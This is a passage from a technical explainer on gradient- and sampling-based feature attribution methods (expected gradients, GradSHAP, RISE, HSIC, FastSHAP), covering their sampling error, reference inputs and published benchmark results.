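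SIGMA, a method by Henry and colleagues, doesn't need a chosen reference input. It starts at the original image and changes all its pixels slightly at random in two opposite directions. It uses the difference between the two outputs to find which way to move to lower the classifier's confidence, and repeats this until the confidence is below 1%. Each iteration takes two queries without a gradient and one with a gradient, and the number of iterations varies. Because the result is partly random, Henry and colleagues average over seven paths.

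SIGMA scales the gradients at every step so that they sum to the drop in confidence. Completeness then holds even when the steps are too coarse, so the gap can no longer be used to detect that problem. A person can still see the original object in the final image, although the classifier no longer recognises it. Sundararajan and colleagues had warned against using such adversarial images as the reference input, because the attribution may then reflect both the object's features and the tiny changes that fooled the network.

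## GradSHAP: sampling reference inputs and points on the path

Integrated Gradients gives a feature a score of zero if its value is the same in the input and the reference input, even if the feature matters to the prediction. This happened with the photograph of black jets. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, a 2020 article in the online journal Distill, gives a medical example. Suppose a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and the reference value for every feature is zero. A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, yet for a patient with that reading, blood sugar would get a score of zero even though it led the model to predict danger. GradSHAP depends less on any one reference input because it draws many at random and averages over them.

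### Choices of reference input

The Distill article compared several reference inputs on Inception V4, an image classifier. Any single colour has the same blind spot for its own pixels as black does, and the alternatives have drawbacks too:

| Reference input | Reason to use it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Image as different as possible from the original | Every pixel differs from the original | Still contains much information about the original |
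| Blurred copy | Looks to a person like an image with information missing | Favours pixels that differ from their neighbours |
| Uniform random noise | Favours no colour | Some pixels match the original by chance and score close to zero |
| Gaussian noise around the original | The user can set its strength | Chance matches, as with uniform noise |
| Images from the training data | Come from the same distribution as the model's inputs | Needs many draws |

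Averaging over many noise images removes the chance matches. But if the noise is Gaussian and centred on the original image, averaging can also remove the feature scores themselves. In a linear model, the positive and negative differences cancel, so every feature scores zero except where the noise is cut off at the limits of the pixel range.

The article tested the reference inputs on 1,000 correctly classified images by replacing the highest-scored pixels with an average value or with blurred pixels. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the others. The blurred reference did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring, so the result depends partly on whether the test and the attribution represent a missing pixel in the same way. In another test, which removed a box around the centre of mass of each attribution, all the reference inputs did about equally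 well and only slightly better than random noise, perhaps because the object is usually in the middle of the picture.

All these runs used 500 gradient queries. With a fixed reference image, the results need fewer queries to stabilize, and the comparison does not account for this difference. The article does not name a best choice.

### Expected gradients

The obvious way to average over reference inputs is to run Integrated Gradients from each one, but 100 reference inputs with 100 steps each would take 10,000 gradient queries. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, proposed a cheaper way, which they called expected gradients. It samples the reference input and the point on the path together:

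1. Draw a reference input x′ from a background set, usually the training data.
2. Draw a number α between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
3. Compute the gradient at x′ + α(x − x′) and multiply it, feature by feature, by xᵢ − xᵢ′.
4. Repeat K times and average the results.

As a formula, with x′ₖ and αₖ for the k-th draw and x′ₖ,ᵢ for feature i of x′ₖ:

EGᵢ(x) ≈ (1/K) × Σₖ₌₁ᴷ (xᵢ − x′ₖ,ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ₖ + αₖ(x − x′ₖ))

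Each draw takes one gradient query, so K is the query budget. Completeness holds for each reference input separately, and averaging preserves it. As K grows, the attributions therefore approach a total of

Σᵢ EGᵢ(x) = F(x) − average of F(x′) over the background set

If the classifier gives "sheep" a probability of 0.9 for this photograph and 0.01 on average over the background set, the scores add up to 0.89. They explain why the classifier gives "sheep" a higher probability for this photograph than for the average photograph.

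A black pixel can now get credit, because most of the reference images are not black at that position. In a linear model with weights wᵢ, however, a feature still scores zero when it equals its average in the background set, because the formula reduces to wᵢ times the difference between xᵢ and that average. This is easier to defend than giving no credit to a blood sugar of zero, since an average blood sugar doesn't set a patient apart from the others.

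The points on the path are also stranger when the reference is a photograph instead of a black image, because they are blends of two photographs, such as a sheep fading into a kitchen, rather than dimmed versions of one. The classifier has probably never seen such blends in training, and its gradients there may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary photographs.

Still, the method passed one test in which the right answer was known. The Distill article used a network trained on images of handwritten digits, each with a patch in the top left corner whose brightness indicated the digit. Expected gradients highlighted the patch. A simple edge detector traced the digit, which looks more convincing to a person, but removing the patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it.

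Erion and colleagues wanted the method mainly for training. They penalised a network whenever its attributions had an undesirable pattern, such as sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. This requires new attributions at every training step, which would have been very slow with Integrated Gradients because it needs 20 to 300 gradients. A single draw for each training example was enough, because the sampling errors average out over many steps. Explaining one prediction involves no training steps to average over, and they took 100 draws for the attribution maps in their figures.

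Erion and colleagues also compared expected gradients with Integrated Gradients on 18 measures, using synthetic data with correlated features. Expected gradients scored higher on 17 of them, by 0.1% to 7%. They report a p-value of 0.00007, but their test assumes the 18 measures are independent. Many are variations on one another, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value indicates.

### GradSHAP and the optional noise

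GradSHAP is expected gradients with an optional extra step. Two widely used libraries implement it. It is called GradientShap in Captum, which works with PyTorch models, and GradientExplainer in SHAP.

The extra step adds Gaussian noise to a copy of the input. Captum does this for each draw, before it picks a reference input and a random point on the line between the reference and the noisy copy. The idea comes from SmoothGrad, which averages attributions over noisy copies of an image to get a cleaner map. SHAP's tutorial *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet* describes the explainer as a combination of Integrated Gradients, SHAP and SmoothGrad.

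Adding noise makes the attribution describe a small neighbourhood of the input, which helps if the gradients vary erratically from one point to the next. In Captum's code, the distance in step 3 is measured from the reference input to the noisy copy, so the scores add up to the average output over the noisy copies minus the average output over the reference inputs. The user has to choose the strength of the noise, which also adds random variation. Both libraries leave the noise off by default, and without it GradSHAP and expected gradients are the same method.

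### When the result approximates SHAP values

According to Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, GradSHAP approximates Shapley values by assuming that the features are independent and that the explanation model is linear between the input and the reference inputs.

Independence matters because of how SHAP defines an absent feature. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) describes the original definition, in which v(S) is the model's average output over all cases that share the input's values for the features in S. If sheep with black heads usually have black fleeces, then fixing the head as black means averaging mostly over black fleeces. GradSHAP draws its reference inputs without regard to the input being explained, which is equivalent to averaging over the matching cases only if the features are independent.

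Linearity matters because GradSHAP follows the straight line from each reference input, while the Shapley value follows the edges of the box. The two methods give the same attributions for a linear model, but they also agree for a product such as x₁·x₂ and for the earlier formula for the sheep's head and fleece, so linearity is a stronger condition than GradSHAP needs. They disagree for min(x₁, x₂), and taking more samples doesn't bring them closer.

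*Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler definition of SHAP values that replaces absent features with values from a randomly drawn reference input. Under this definition, SHAP values and expected gradients always have the same total, whether or not the features are independent, but they can divide that total differently among the features.

When features depend on each other, GradSHAP can differ from the original SHAP definition without being wrong. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that computes y² and ignores a second feature, x. In nearly all the data, x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, but the input to explain is the rare case x = 5, y = 5. The model outputs 25 for this input, compared with an average of about 2.5. The original definition splits the difference of 22.5 equally because either value alone is enough to identify the rare case,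 so x gets 11.25 although the model never uses it. GradSHAP gives x nothing, because the gradient with respect to x is zero everywhere, and gives y the full 22.5. GradSHAP's answer is the right one for someone checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature.

### How the sampling error depends on K

Because GradSHAP draws at random, two runs on the same input give different scores. The size of the difference can be worked out for a small example:

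F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂

with the input (1, 1) and, to begin with, (0, 0) as the only reference input. At a fraction α of the way, the gradient for x₁ is α. Its average over the line is 0.5, which is the true attribution for x₁ and, by symmetry, for x₂.

Integrated Gradients with 100 evenly spaced steps gives 0.505. GradSHAP averages K random values of α instead. One such value has a standard deviation of 1/√12, or about 0.289, and the standard deviation of the average is

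0.289 / √K

GradSHAP's typical error is 0.13 with 5 samples and 0.029 with 100. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, but only twice as many steps when the steps are evenly spaced. GradSHAP would need about 3,300 samples to match the error of 0.005 that Integrated Gradients reaches with 100 steps.

That comparison is unfair to GradSHAP, whose purpose is to use more than one reference input. But varying the reference input makes the sampling error larger. Suppose each of its two values is −0.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, independently of the other. The average reference input is still (0, 0), the average output over the reference inputs is still 0, and the true attribution of x₁ is still 0.5. Individual reference inputs disagree widely about it, though:

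| Reference input | Integrated Gradients score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | 1.125 | 0.125 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The variance of a single draw rises from 0.083 to 0.271, so reaching the same accuracy takes 3.25 times as many samples. Slightly more than half of the total variance, 0.141, comes from differences between reference inputs, and the rest comes from the random position on the path.

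This is why it makes sense to draw a new reference input for every query. With 100 queries, using ten randomly drawn reference inputs with ten steps each leaves a typical error of about 0.12, even if ten steps are enough to compute each integral exactly. Drawing a new reference input for each of the 100 queries reduces the error to 0.052.

Varying the reference input also affects the ranking of the features, and tests such as deletion and insertion use only that ranking. With (0, 0) as the only reference input, x₁ and x₂ have the same gradient at every point, so they always tie, as they should. With varying reference inputs, their scores in each draw differ by the difference between the two reference values, whatever α is. After five draws, the scores of these two equally important features typically differ by about 0.32, and which one ranks first is random.

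The Distill article reports that, on real images and with the same number of samples, the sum of the scores approached its target more slowly for expected gradients than for Integrated Gradients.

### Library defaults

Captum takes 5 samples unless the user asks for more, and SHAP takes 200. In the example, these defaults imply the following typical errors, for a true score of 0.5:

| Samples (K) | One reference input | Varying reference inputs |
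|---|---|---|
| 5 (Captum default) | 0.129 (26%) | 0.233 (47%) |
| 100 | 0.029 (6%) | 0.052 (10%) |
| 200 (SHAP default) | 0.020 (4%) | 0.037 (7%) |

The percentages will differ for an image classifier, but the ratio between the typical errors at the two defaults is the same for any model, because forty times as many samples reduce the typical error by a factor of √40, or about 6.3. GradSHAP with default settings can therefore give a rough estimate or a fairly stable one, depending on the library. The usage example in Captum's documentation supplies 20 reference images but leaves the number of samples at 5, so each input's attribution uses at most five of those images.

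To help check the scores, SHAP can return variances along with them, and Captum can return the completeness gap for each draw. As with Integrated Gradients, a small average gap doesn't prove that the scores are accurate. Repeating the run with a different random seed and comparing the scores feature by feature is a more direct test, but it doubles the number of queries.

### Unequal weights for reference inputs

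Expected gradients weights every draw from the background set equally. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues argue in *Weighted Average Gradients for Feature Attribution* (2025) that this lets poor reference inputs distort the average. For example, when a reference image shares the object's colours, the object receives almost no attribution.

Their method runs Integrated Gradients from each reference input, then tests each attribution by masking the highest-scored pixels until the model's class score falls by half. Better attributions require masking fewer pixels, so each reference input gets a weight inversely proportional to the number masked. If three reference inputs require masking 1%, 2% and 4% of the pixels, their weights are 57%, 29% and 14%.

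On six convolutional networks, the weighted average improved the deletion score by 24% to 35% compared with expected gradients. For ResNet50, the score fell from 0.045 to 0.029. This advantage is partly built in, because the method chooses its weights with one deletion test and Tran and colleagues then evaluate it with another on the same image. The overlap between the attribution and the labelled outline of the object is more independent evidence. It improved by 7% to 17%, going by the scores in the paper. (The paper lists a gain of 15% for VGG19, but a rise from 0.427 to 0.457 is only 7%.)

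Tran and colleagues used five to ten reference inputs per image. With so few, a single bad one strongly affects an unweighted average, so the advantage may be smaller with a larger sample.

They also prove that weighting reduces the variance, but the proof assumes that reference inputs with better deletion results have less variable attributions, which is much of what they needed to prove. They also claim that dropping the worst reference inputs saves 40% to 50% of the computation. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the method, because they have to run Integrated Gradients from a reference input before they can tell whether to drop it.

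The weights also change what the scores mean. The scores now add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and a weighted average of its outputs for the reference inputs. Because the weights depend on the image, two photographs explained with the same background set are no longer compared with the same average.

### An application to bank forecasts

In some applications, the question determines the reference input. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, consider how banks explain changes in their credit loss forecasts. The loan portfolio, the economic scenario and the models may all change between runs, and risk managers want to know how much each change contributed. Banks usually replace the inputs one at a time and record how the forecast moves, but the measured contributions depend on the order of replacement.

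Mei and Lin examine GradSHAP as one of the alternatives. If last year's run forecast losses of $100 million, this year's run forecasts $130 million, and a background set of plausible earlier runs averages $110 million, GradSHAP's scores add up to $20 million, but the managers asked about the $30 million increase since last year. Explaining that increase requires a background set containing only last year's run, which makes GradSHAP a random approximation of Integrated Gradients. Evenly spaced steps would usually be more accurate for the same number of queries. A broader background set makes sense when the managers are unsure which earlier run to compare with.

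Gradients are also a problem because risk models often sort loan balances and economic variables into brackets. The forecast is flat within a bracket and jumps at its edge, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and GradSHAP misses the jumps. A change of model version or a new set of loans has no meaningful halfway point. Mei and Lin suggest treating such changes as separate players in a Shapley calculation and using gradients only for the continuous inputs. They also recommend fixing the random seed and reporting standard errors, so that others can reproduce the attribution. Their paper is a proposal and reports no numerical results.

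## RISE: averaging the model's output over thousands of random masks

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) hides random parts of an image, records the class probability each time, and gives a pixel a high score if the probability tends to be high when that pixel is visible. Because RISE uses no gradients, it can detect jumps in a model's output, which GradSHAP cannot.

Earlier methods hid one region at a time. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) explains that this can miss the combined effect of several regions. For example, hiding one eye in a picture of a face may barely lower the probability, while hiding the eye and the mouth together may lower it a lot. Random masks hide many regions at once, so some of them hide both the eye and the mouth.

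### From an average to a weighted sum of masks

Let f be the probability of the class in question, I the image and M a random mask, with the value 1 where a pixel is visible and 0 where it is hidden. Multiplying the two pixel by pixel gives the masked image, I ⊙ M. Petsiuk and colleagues define the score of pixel λ as the expected output given that λ is visible:

S(λ) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

As a sum over all possible masks m, this is

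S(λ) = Σₘ f(I ⊙ m) × P[M = m | M(λ) = 1]

By the definition of conditional probability, the last factor equals P[M = m and M(λ) = 1] divided by P[M(λ) = 1]. The numerator is P[M = m] for a mask that shows λ and zero for a mask that hides it, which is the same as m(λ) × P[M = m]. The denominator is p, the probability that a pixel is visible. So

S(λ) = (1/p) × Σₘ f(I ⊙ m) × m(λ) × P[M = m]

There are far too many masks to try them all, so RISE draws N of them at random:

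S(λ) ≈ (1/(pN)) × Σₖ₌₁ᴺ f(I ⊙ Mₖ) × Mₖ(λ)

The map is therefore a sum of the masks, each weighted by the model's output on the masked input. The query budget K equals the number of masks, N.

RISE uses the same N outputs to score every pixel. A classifier computes all its class probabilities in one forward pass, so the maps for "sheep" and "cow" can come from the same queries, whereas a gradient method needs a separate backward pass for each class. RISE can also explain outputs other than class probabilities. Petsiuk et al. applied it to a captioning system by using the probability of the next word, which gave separate maps for "horse" and "carriage" in the caption "A horse and carriage on a city street."

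### Coarse masks

RISE makes each mask in three steps:

1. Draw a grid of 7 × 7 cells and make each cell visible with probability p = 0.5.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, using bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells smoothly.
3. Cut out a piece the size of the image at a random position.

For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels and the enlarged grid measures 256 × 256. Interpolation leaves many mask values between 0 and 1, so RISE dims some pixels without hiding them completely. The random position moves the cell borders from mask to mask, which keeps the grid from showing up in the final map.

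Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons for not masking each pixel independently. Slight changes to individual pixels can greatly change a classifier's output, as in adversarial images. Masking pixels independently would also allow 2^50,176 possible masks, and a larger space requires more samples.

How much a single cell can change the output matters more than the number of possible masks. A cell of 1,024 pixels may hold a sheep's whole head, while a single pixel almost never makes a measurable difference. If the pixels are masked independently and the cell's effect is divided evenly among them, each pixel's effect is 1,024 times smaller. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of masks, so detecting a pixel's effect takes about a million times as many masks. The number of possible masks can't be the whole explanation, because even a 7 × 7 grid has about 560 trillion,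 of which RISE tries a few thousand.

RISE cannot cleanly separate two features that are much closer together than the width of a mask grid cell. In *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) tried grids from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 on two photographs of dogs. The finer grids produced more distinct peaks, which picked out individual dogs. A finer grid made independent runs differ more for one photograph and less for the other, so the effect of grid size on noise depends on the image.

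### Why it takes thousands

Suppose a model ignores the masks and always outputs the same value, c. Every cell should then score c. But RISE adds up c once for each mask that shows the cell and divides by pN, the expected number of such masks, instead of the actual number. With 100 masks, a cell is visible in 50 of them on average, and 5 more or fewer is typical. A cell that happens to be visible 55 times scores 1.1c, and one that is visible 45 times scores 0.9c. In general, the typical error is

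c × √((1 − p) / (pN))

which is c/√N at p = 0.5.

Now suppose the output depends on ten of the image's 49 cells and equals the share of those ten that are visible. When a given relevant cell is visible, on average 4.5 of the other nine are too, so its score is (1 + 4.5)/10 = 0.55. An irrelevant cell scores 0.50. The gap RISE has to detect is therefore 0.05, which is smaller than the typical error of a single score at 100 masks, about 0.055.

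| Masks (N) | Error if the output is always c | Error for an irrelevant cell | Chance that a given irrelevant cell outranks a given relevant one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% of c | 0.055 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% of c | 0.017 | 1.6% |
| 4,000 | 1.6% of c | 0.009 | 0.001% |
| 8,000 | 1.1% of c | 0.006 | Negligible |

RISE's ranking in this example is only moderately better than chance with 100 masks, the number Pan and colleagues used for RISE in their comparison, but almost always right with 4,000.

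Dividing each cell's sum by the number of masks in which it was visible avoids much of this noise. This correction eliminates the error in the first example. In the second, it lowers the typical error at 100 masks from 0.055 to 0.022 and the chance of a wrong ranking from 25% to about 1%. The original formula would need about eleven times as many masks to rank the cells as reliably. The correction helps less when the classifier's output varies widely between masks, because it doesn't remove the noise from the other cells. *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling* (Englebert, Stassin and colleagues, 2023) uses this correction in its variant of RISE.

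Both examples ignore upsampling and treat every cell as fully visible or fully hidden. The intermediate values that upsampling produces vary less from mask to mask, which reduces the error for a constant output by about a third. But upsampling also blends relevant cells into their neighbours and narrows the gap between their scores, so the ranking may not improve.

### How well independent runs agree

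As expected from the examples, maps from small numbers of masks were mostly noise in measurements on real models. *GeoXplain* (2026), which applies attribution methods to weather-forecasting models, compared maps from independent sets of masks. The average correlation between maps was about 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024.

These two figures fit well with the assumptions that only sampling noise makes two maps differ and that its variance is inversely proportional to the number of masks. Under those assumptions, a correlation of 0.68 at 1,024 masks implies correlations of 0.06 at 32 masks, about 0.89 at 4,000 and about 0.94 at 8,000. The test covered only nine cases, and photographs may behave differently.

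Brunke and colleagues ran RISE three times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 32,768 masks per run, about four times the number in the original experiments on the same type of classifier. They counted a map as converged if the distances between the three runs were below a fixed threshold, and only 389 of the images passed. They set the threshold at the peak of the histogram of distances and checked by eye that it gave sensible results. A looser threshold would have passed more images, so the result shows that convergence varies greatly between images but does not establish a general failure rate for RISE.

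The map for one image, of a goldfish, failed to converge at p = 0.5. It converged at p = 0.1, but only as the number of masks approached 32,768. This improvement seems odd, because lowering p to 0.1 should triple the error when the output is constant. With half the picture visible, enough of the goldfish probably shows in nearly every mask for the classifier to recognise it, so the output hardly varies and the map is mostly the counting noise from the first example. With only a tenth visible, whether the classifier recognises the goldfish depends on which parts of the picture are showing.

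Using more masks doesn't remove RISE's dependence on the reference input. RISE sets hidden pixels to zero after the usual preprocessing, which for this classifier corresponds to the average colour of the training data. Brunke et al. also tried black, grey, white and a blurred copy of the photograph, using 16,384 masks and only images whose maps had converged. The choice could change which parts of the image RISE highlighted. In a photograph of a bird, RISE highlighted the left wing with one reference input and the feet with another.

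Masking is a particular problem for medical images. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* that blacking out part of a microscope slide creates shapes that do not occur in tissue, which distorts the attribution. They also say that RISE-style methods need thousands of forward passes per slide.

### The original experiments

Petsiuk and colleagues chose the number of masks by trial, using 4,000 for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. They compared RISE on ImageNet with Grad-CAM and two black-box methods, a sliding window and LIME. The sliding window method hides one square of the image at a time. LIME hides random combinations of image segments and fits a linear model to the outputs.

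| Method | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE had the lowest deletion score and the highest insertion score on both classifiers. Its lead over LIME in deletion on VGG16 was 0.003, close to the standard deviation of RISE's score over three runs, 0.0025. Its other leads were much larger than the variation between runs.

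However, the black-box methods had different query budgets. LIME used 1,000 samples. The sliding-window method moved a 64 × 64 pixel square 8 pixels at a time, which gives 441 positions. On ResNet50, RISE had eight times as many queries as LIME and about 18 times as many as the sliding window. The table doesn't show whether RISE would still have done best with 1,000 masks.

The RISE paper used the pointing game to compare RISE with white-box methods on two photo datasets, PASCAL VOC and MSCOCO. Its closest rivals were CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, and contrastive excitation backprop, which comes from the paper that introduced the pointing game. CAM works only with certain architectures, so it has no result for VGG16.

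| Classifier and data | RISE | Contrastive excitation backprop | CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, VOC | 87.3% | 80.0% | – |
| VGG16, MSCOCO | 50.7% | 49.6% | – |
| ResNet50, VOC | 88.9% | 89.2% | 90.6% |
| ResNet50, MSCOCO | 55.6% | 57.4% | 58.4% |

RISE ranked first on VGG16 and third on ResNet50. That is a good result for a method that uses only the model's outputs, but no method in this test was best on both classifiers.

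Petsiuk et al. acknowledge that RISE is computationally heavy because it needs many forward passes. They also report that sampling sometimes makes its maps noisy, especially when objects vary in size. In some of the failures they show, the map highlights the important features but also has noise scattered over the background. Results still vary little between their three runs because averaging over thousands of images hides the noise in individual maps.

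### Averages instead of differences

A RISE score is an average output, so it means something different from an Integrated Gradients or GradSHAP score. Covert and colleagues classify methods that hide features partly by how they summarise each feature's influence. They list RISE under "mean when included", the sliding window under the effect of removing one feature, and SHAP under the Shapley value.

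The sheep from the earlier example can show the difference. The probability of "sheep" was 0.1 with neither region visible, 0.4 with only the head, 0.3 with only the fleece and 0.9 with both. Add a third region, the grass, which has no influence at all. With p = 0.5 and enough masks to remove the noise, the scores are:

| Region | RISE score | Average output when visible minus average when hidden | Shapley value |
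|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Fleece | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Grass | 0.425 | 0 | 0 |

The grass scores 0.425 although it has no effect on the output, because 0.425 is the average output over all masks. RISE therefore fails the dummy axiom, which requires an irrelevant feature to score zero. A region that lowers the probability would also get a positive score, but below 0.425. Someone who sees only the map can't tell whether a low score marks an irrelevant region or evidence against the class.

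The three scores add up to 1.675, which is neither the output of 0.9 nor the increase of 0.8 over the fully hidden image. RISE therefore has no completeness gap to check. The main way to test a map's stability is to rerun the method with new masks.

The differences in the third column need no additional queries. At p = 0.5, each one is twice the difference between the RISE score and the average output over all masks, which RISE has already computed. In this example they equal the Shapley values, but only because no interaction involves more than two regions. If the output is 1 when three regions are all visible and 0 otherwise, each region's difference is ¼ and its Shapley value is ⅓. The differences add up to ¾, although the output rises by 1 from all hidden to all visible.

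Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change their order, so this conversion has no effect on deletion, insertion or the pointing game. The conversion matters when someone wants to know how much a region contributed.

### Variants that use fewer queries

Petsiuk and colleagues suggested that choosing masks more intelligently might reduce the number needed. One later method uses Sobol indices, which measure how much each image patch contributes to the variation in the output. It draws its masks from quasi-Monte Carlo sequences, which cover the possible masks more evenly than independent random draws. Fel (2024) reports in *Sparks of Explainability* that this halves the computation time compared with the best earlier black-box methods.

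Novello and colleagues used the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a general measure of how strongly two quantities depend on each other. Their method also randomly masks a 7 × 7 grid of patches, with each patch visible half the time. For each patch, it measures how much the distribution of outputs differs between masks that show the patch and masks that hide it. RISE uses only the average output, while HSIC also detects whether a patch makes the output more or less variable. HSIC subtracts averages first, so a constant output gives every patch a score of zero, which avoids the counting noise in RISE.

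HSIC's advantage over Sobol indices is that it needs fewer queries. For a typical error proportional to 1/√n, HSIC needs n queries, while the efficient Sobol estimator needs n × (d + 2), where d is the number of patches. With 49 patches, the Sobol estimator needs 51 times as many queries as HSIC.

Novello et al. compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet images and timed them on ResNet50:

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds per image |
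|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 | 8.43 |
| Sobol indices | 0.121 | 0.370 | 5.25 |
| HSIC, 764 masks | 0.106 | 0.470 | 0.96 |
| HSIC, 1,536 masks | 0.105 | 0.481 | 1.67 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.386 | 1.02 |

The insertion scores are lower than in the original RISE experiments, at least partly because this test starts from a black image rather than a blurred one. HSIC with 764 masks was almost nine times as fast as RISE and slightly faster than Integrated Gradients. HSIC was better than RISE at deletion and clearly worse at insertion, both on this classifier and on the three others tested.

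They attribute the split to the shape of the maps. A sharp map scores better on deletion, because removing a few decisive patches makes the probability collapse. A more spread-out map, like RISE's, scores better on insertion because it adds useful context early. A test on MobileNetV2 supports this. Going from a 6 × 6 to a 10 × 10 grid improved HSIC's deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened its insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340. Another possible reason is that HSIC scores have no sign, so a patch that strongly lowers the probability gets a high score and is added early during insertion.

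The explanation doesn't hold for object detection. On the detector YOLOv4, HSIC took 34 seconds per image, while D-RISE, a version of RISE for detectors, took 155 seconds with 5,000 masks. This time HSIC was better at insertion (0.658 against 0.634) and worse at deletion (0.088 against 0.074).

Most of the speedup comes from using fewer masks. HSIC took roughly 1.1 milliseconds per masked image, and at that speed RISE's 8.43 seconds correspond to nearly 8,000 masks, the number in the original ResNet50 experiments. It therefore matters how good RISE would be with 1,536. Novello et al. addressed this by comparing each method's maps with its own maps from 13,000 masks, on 100 images. HSIC came close to its final ranking with far fewer masks than RISE or Sobol indices. This is good evidence that HSIC needs fewer queries to become stable, but it doesn't establish that the stable map is more accurate.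 Part of RISE's disadvantage might also disappear if it divided each pixel's score by the actual number of masks that left the pixel visible.

HSIC can also use the same queries to score interactions between pairs of patches, which a RISE map cannot show. In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the whiskers on the two sides scored 9.2, while the most important single patch, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2.

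Transformer Input Sampling, a method by Englebert and colleagues for vision transformers, needs no reference input because it removes parts of the image entirely. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, here 196, and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Transformers accept sequences of any length, so the method runs the model on only 98 of the tokens at a time. Each token's score is the model's average output over the sequences that contain it.

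Englebert et al. used 1,024 masks, compared with 4,000 for RISE, and got good results with as few as 128. Each query omits half the tokens and so takes about half the usual computation, which makes the 1,024 queries equivalent to about 512 ordinary ones, roughly an eighth of what RISE needed. Englebert et al. report better deletion, insertion and pointing-game results than existing methods for explaining transformers.

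These savings require access to the model's internals. The method groups the activations from all the transformer's layers into 1,024 clusters and derives its masks from them instead of drawing masks at random. It also has to insert its shortened sequences after the model has turned the patches into tokens. A customer who can only send images to a closed model can't do either. Removing tokens leaves no black holes in the image, but a classifier trained on complete images hasn't seen half-length sequences either, so its outputs for them may still be unusual.

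Like RISE, HSIC has the advantage of needing only black-box access to the model, but researchers still use RISE with thousands of masks. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, a 2026 study of explanations for factory inspection, used RISE as a black-box control with 4,000 masks on an 8 × 8 grid.

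## FastSHAP: a learned explainer against Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP

FastSHAP, a learned explainer from 2021, relies on a model's outputs for partly hidden inputs, as RISE does, but uses them to train a network that can then explain any similar input in a single pass. Its training objective comes from KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017 and which explains each input separately.

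### KernelSHAP's least squares problem

KernelSHAP treats the Shapley values as the solution to a curve-fitting problem. Give each feature a score φᵢ, and predict the output for a set S of visible features by adding their scores to v(∅), the output with everything hidden. The Shapley values are the scores that minimise the weighted squared error of these predictions,

Σ w(S) × [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σᵢ∈S φᵢ ]²

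on the condition that all the scores together add up to the full change in output. The outer sum runs over every set except the empty one and the complete one. The weights are

w(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size.

In the sheep example with two regions, only two sets remain, and they have equal weights. Showing only the head raises the probability by 0.3, and showing only the fleece raises it by 0.2. The scores must therefore minimise

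(0.3 − φ_head)² + (0.2 − φ_fleece)²

while adding up to 0.8. The solution is 0.45 for the head and 0.35 for the fleece, the same Shapley values as before.

When there are many features, KernelSHAP samples sets in proportion to their weights, runs the model on each and solves the least-squares problem for that sample. The weights favour very small and very large sets. With 196 patches, about 17% of the draws show only one patch or hide only one, whereas a typical RISE mask shows about half the image. KernelSHAP has to repeat the sampling and solving for every input.

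### One network for all inputs

Jethani and colleagues replace the separate scores for each input with the outputs of one network, the explainer, and average the same squared error over a whole dataset:

L(θ) = average over x, y and S of [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σᵢ∈S φᵢ(x, y; θ) ]²

Here x is an input, y is a class, θ stands for the explainer's weights, and v is the output for class y when only part of x is visible. One training step works as follows:

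1. Draw an input and a class, and draw a set S with KernelSHAP's probabilities.
2. Run the explainer on the complete input to get a score for every feature.
3. Evaluate v(S) and compare the actual change in output with the sum of the scores in S.
4. Adjust the explainer's weights to reduce the squared error.

None of these steps requires a precomputed Shapley value. For each input, the scores that minimise the average error are the Shapley values, so a network that minimises the error for every input outputs them. This result is exact only with unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible network and perfect training.

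The error doesn't fall to zero even then. In the sheep example, the exact Shapley values miss both outputs by 0.15, because no additive model can reproduce the extra 0.3 that the two regions contribute together. The average squared error is 0.0225 for the exact values and 0.025 for an explainer that outputs 0.5 and 0.3. Only the difference, 0.0025, comes from inaccuracy in the explainer.

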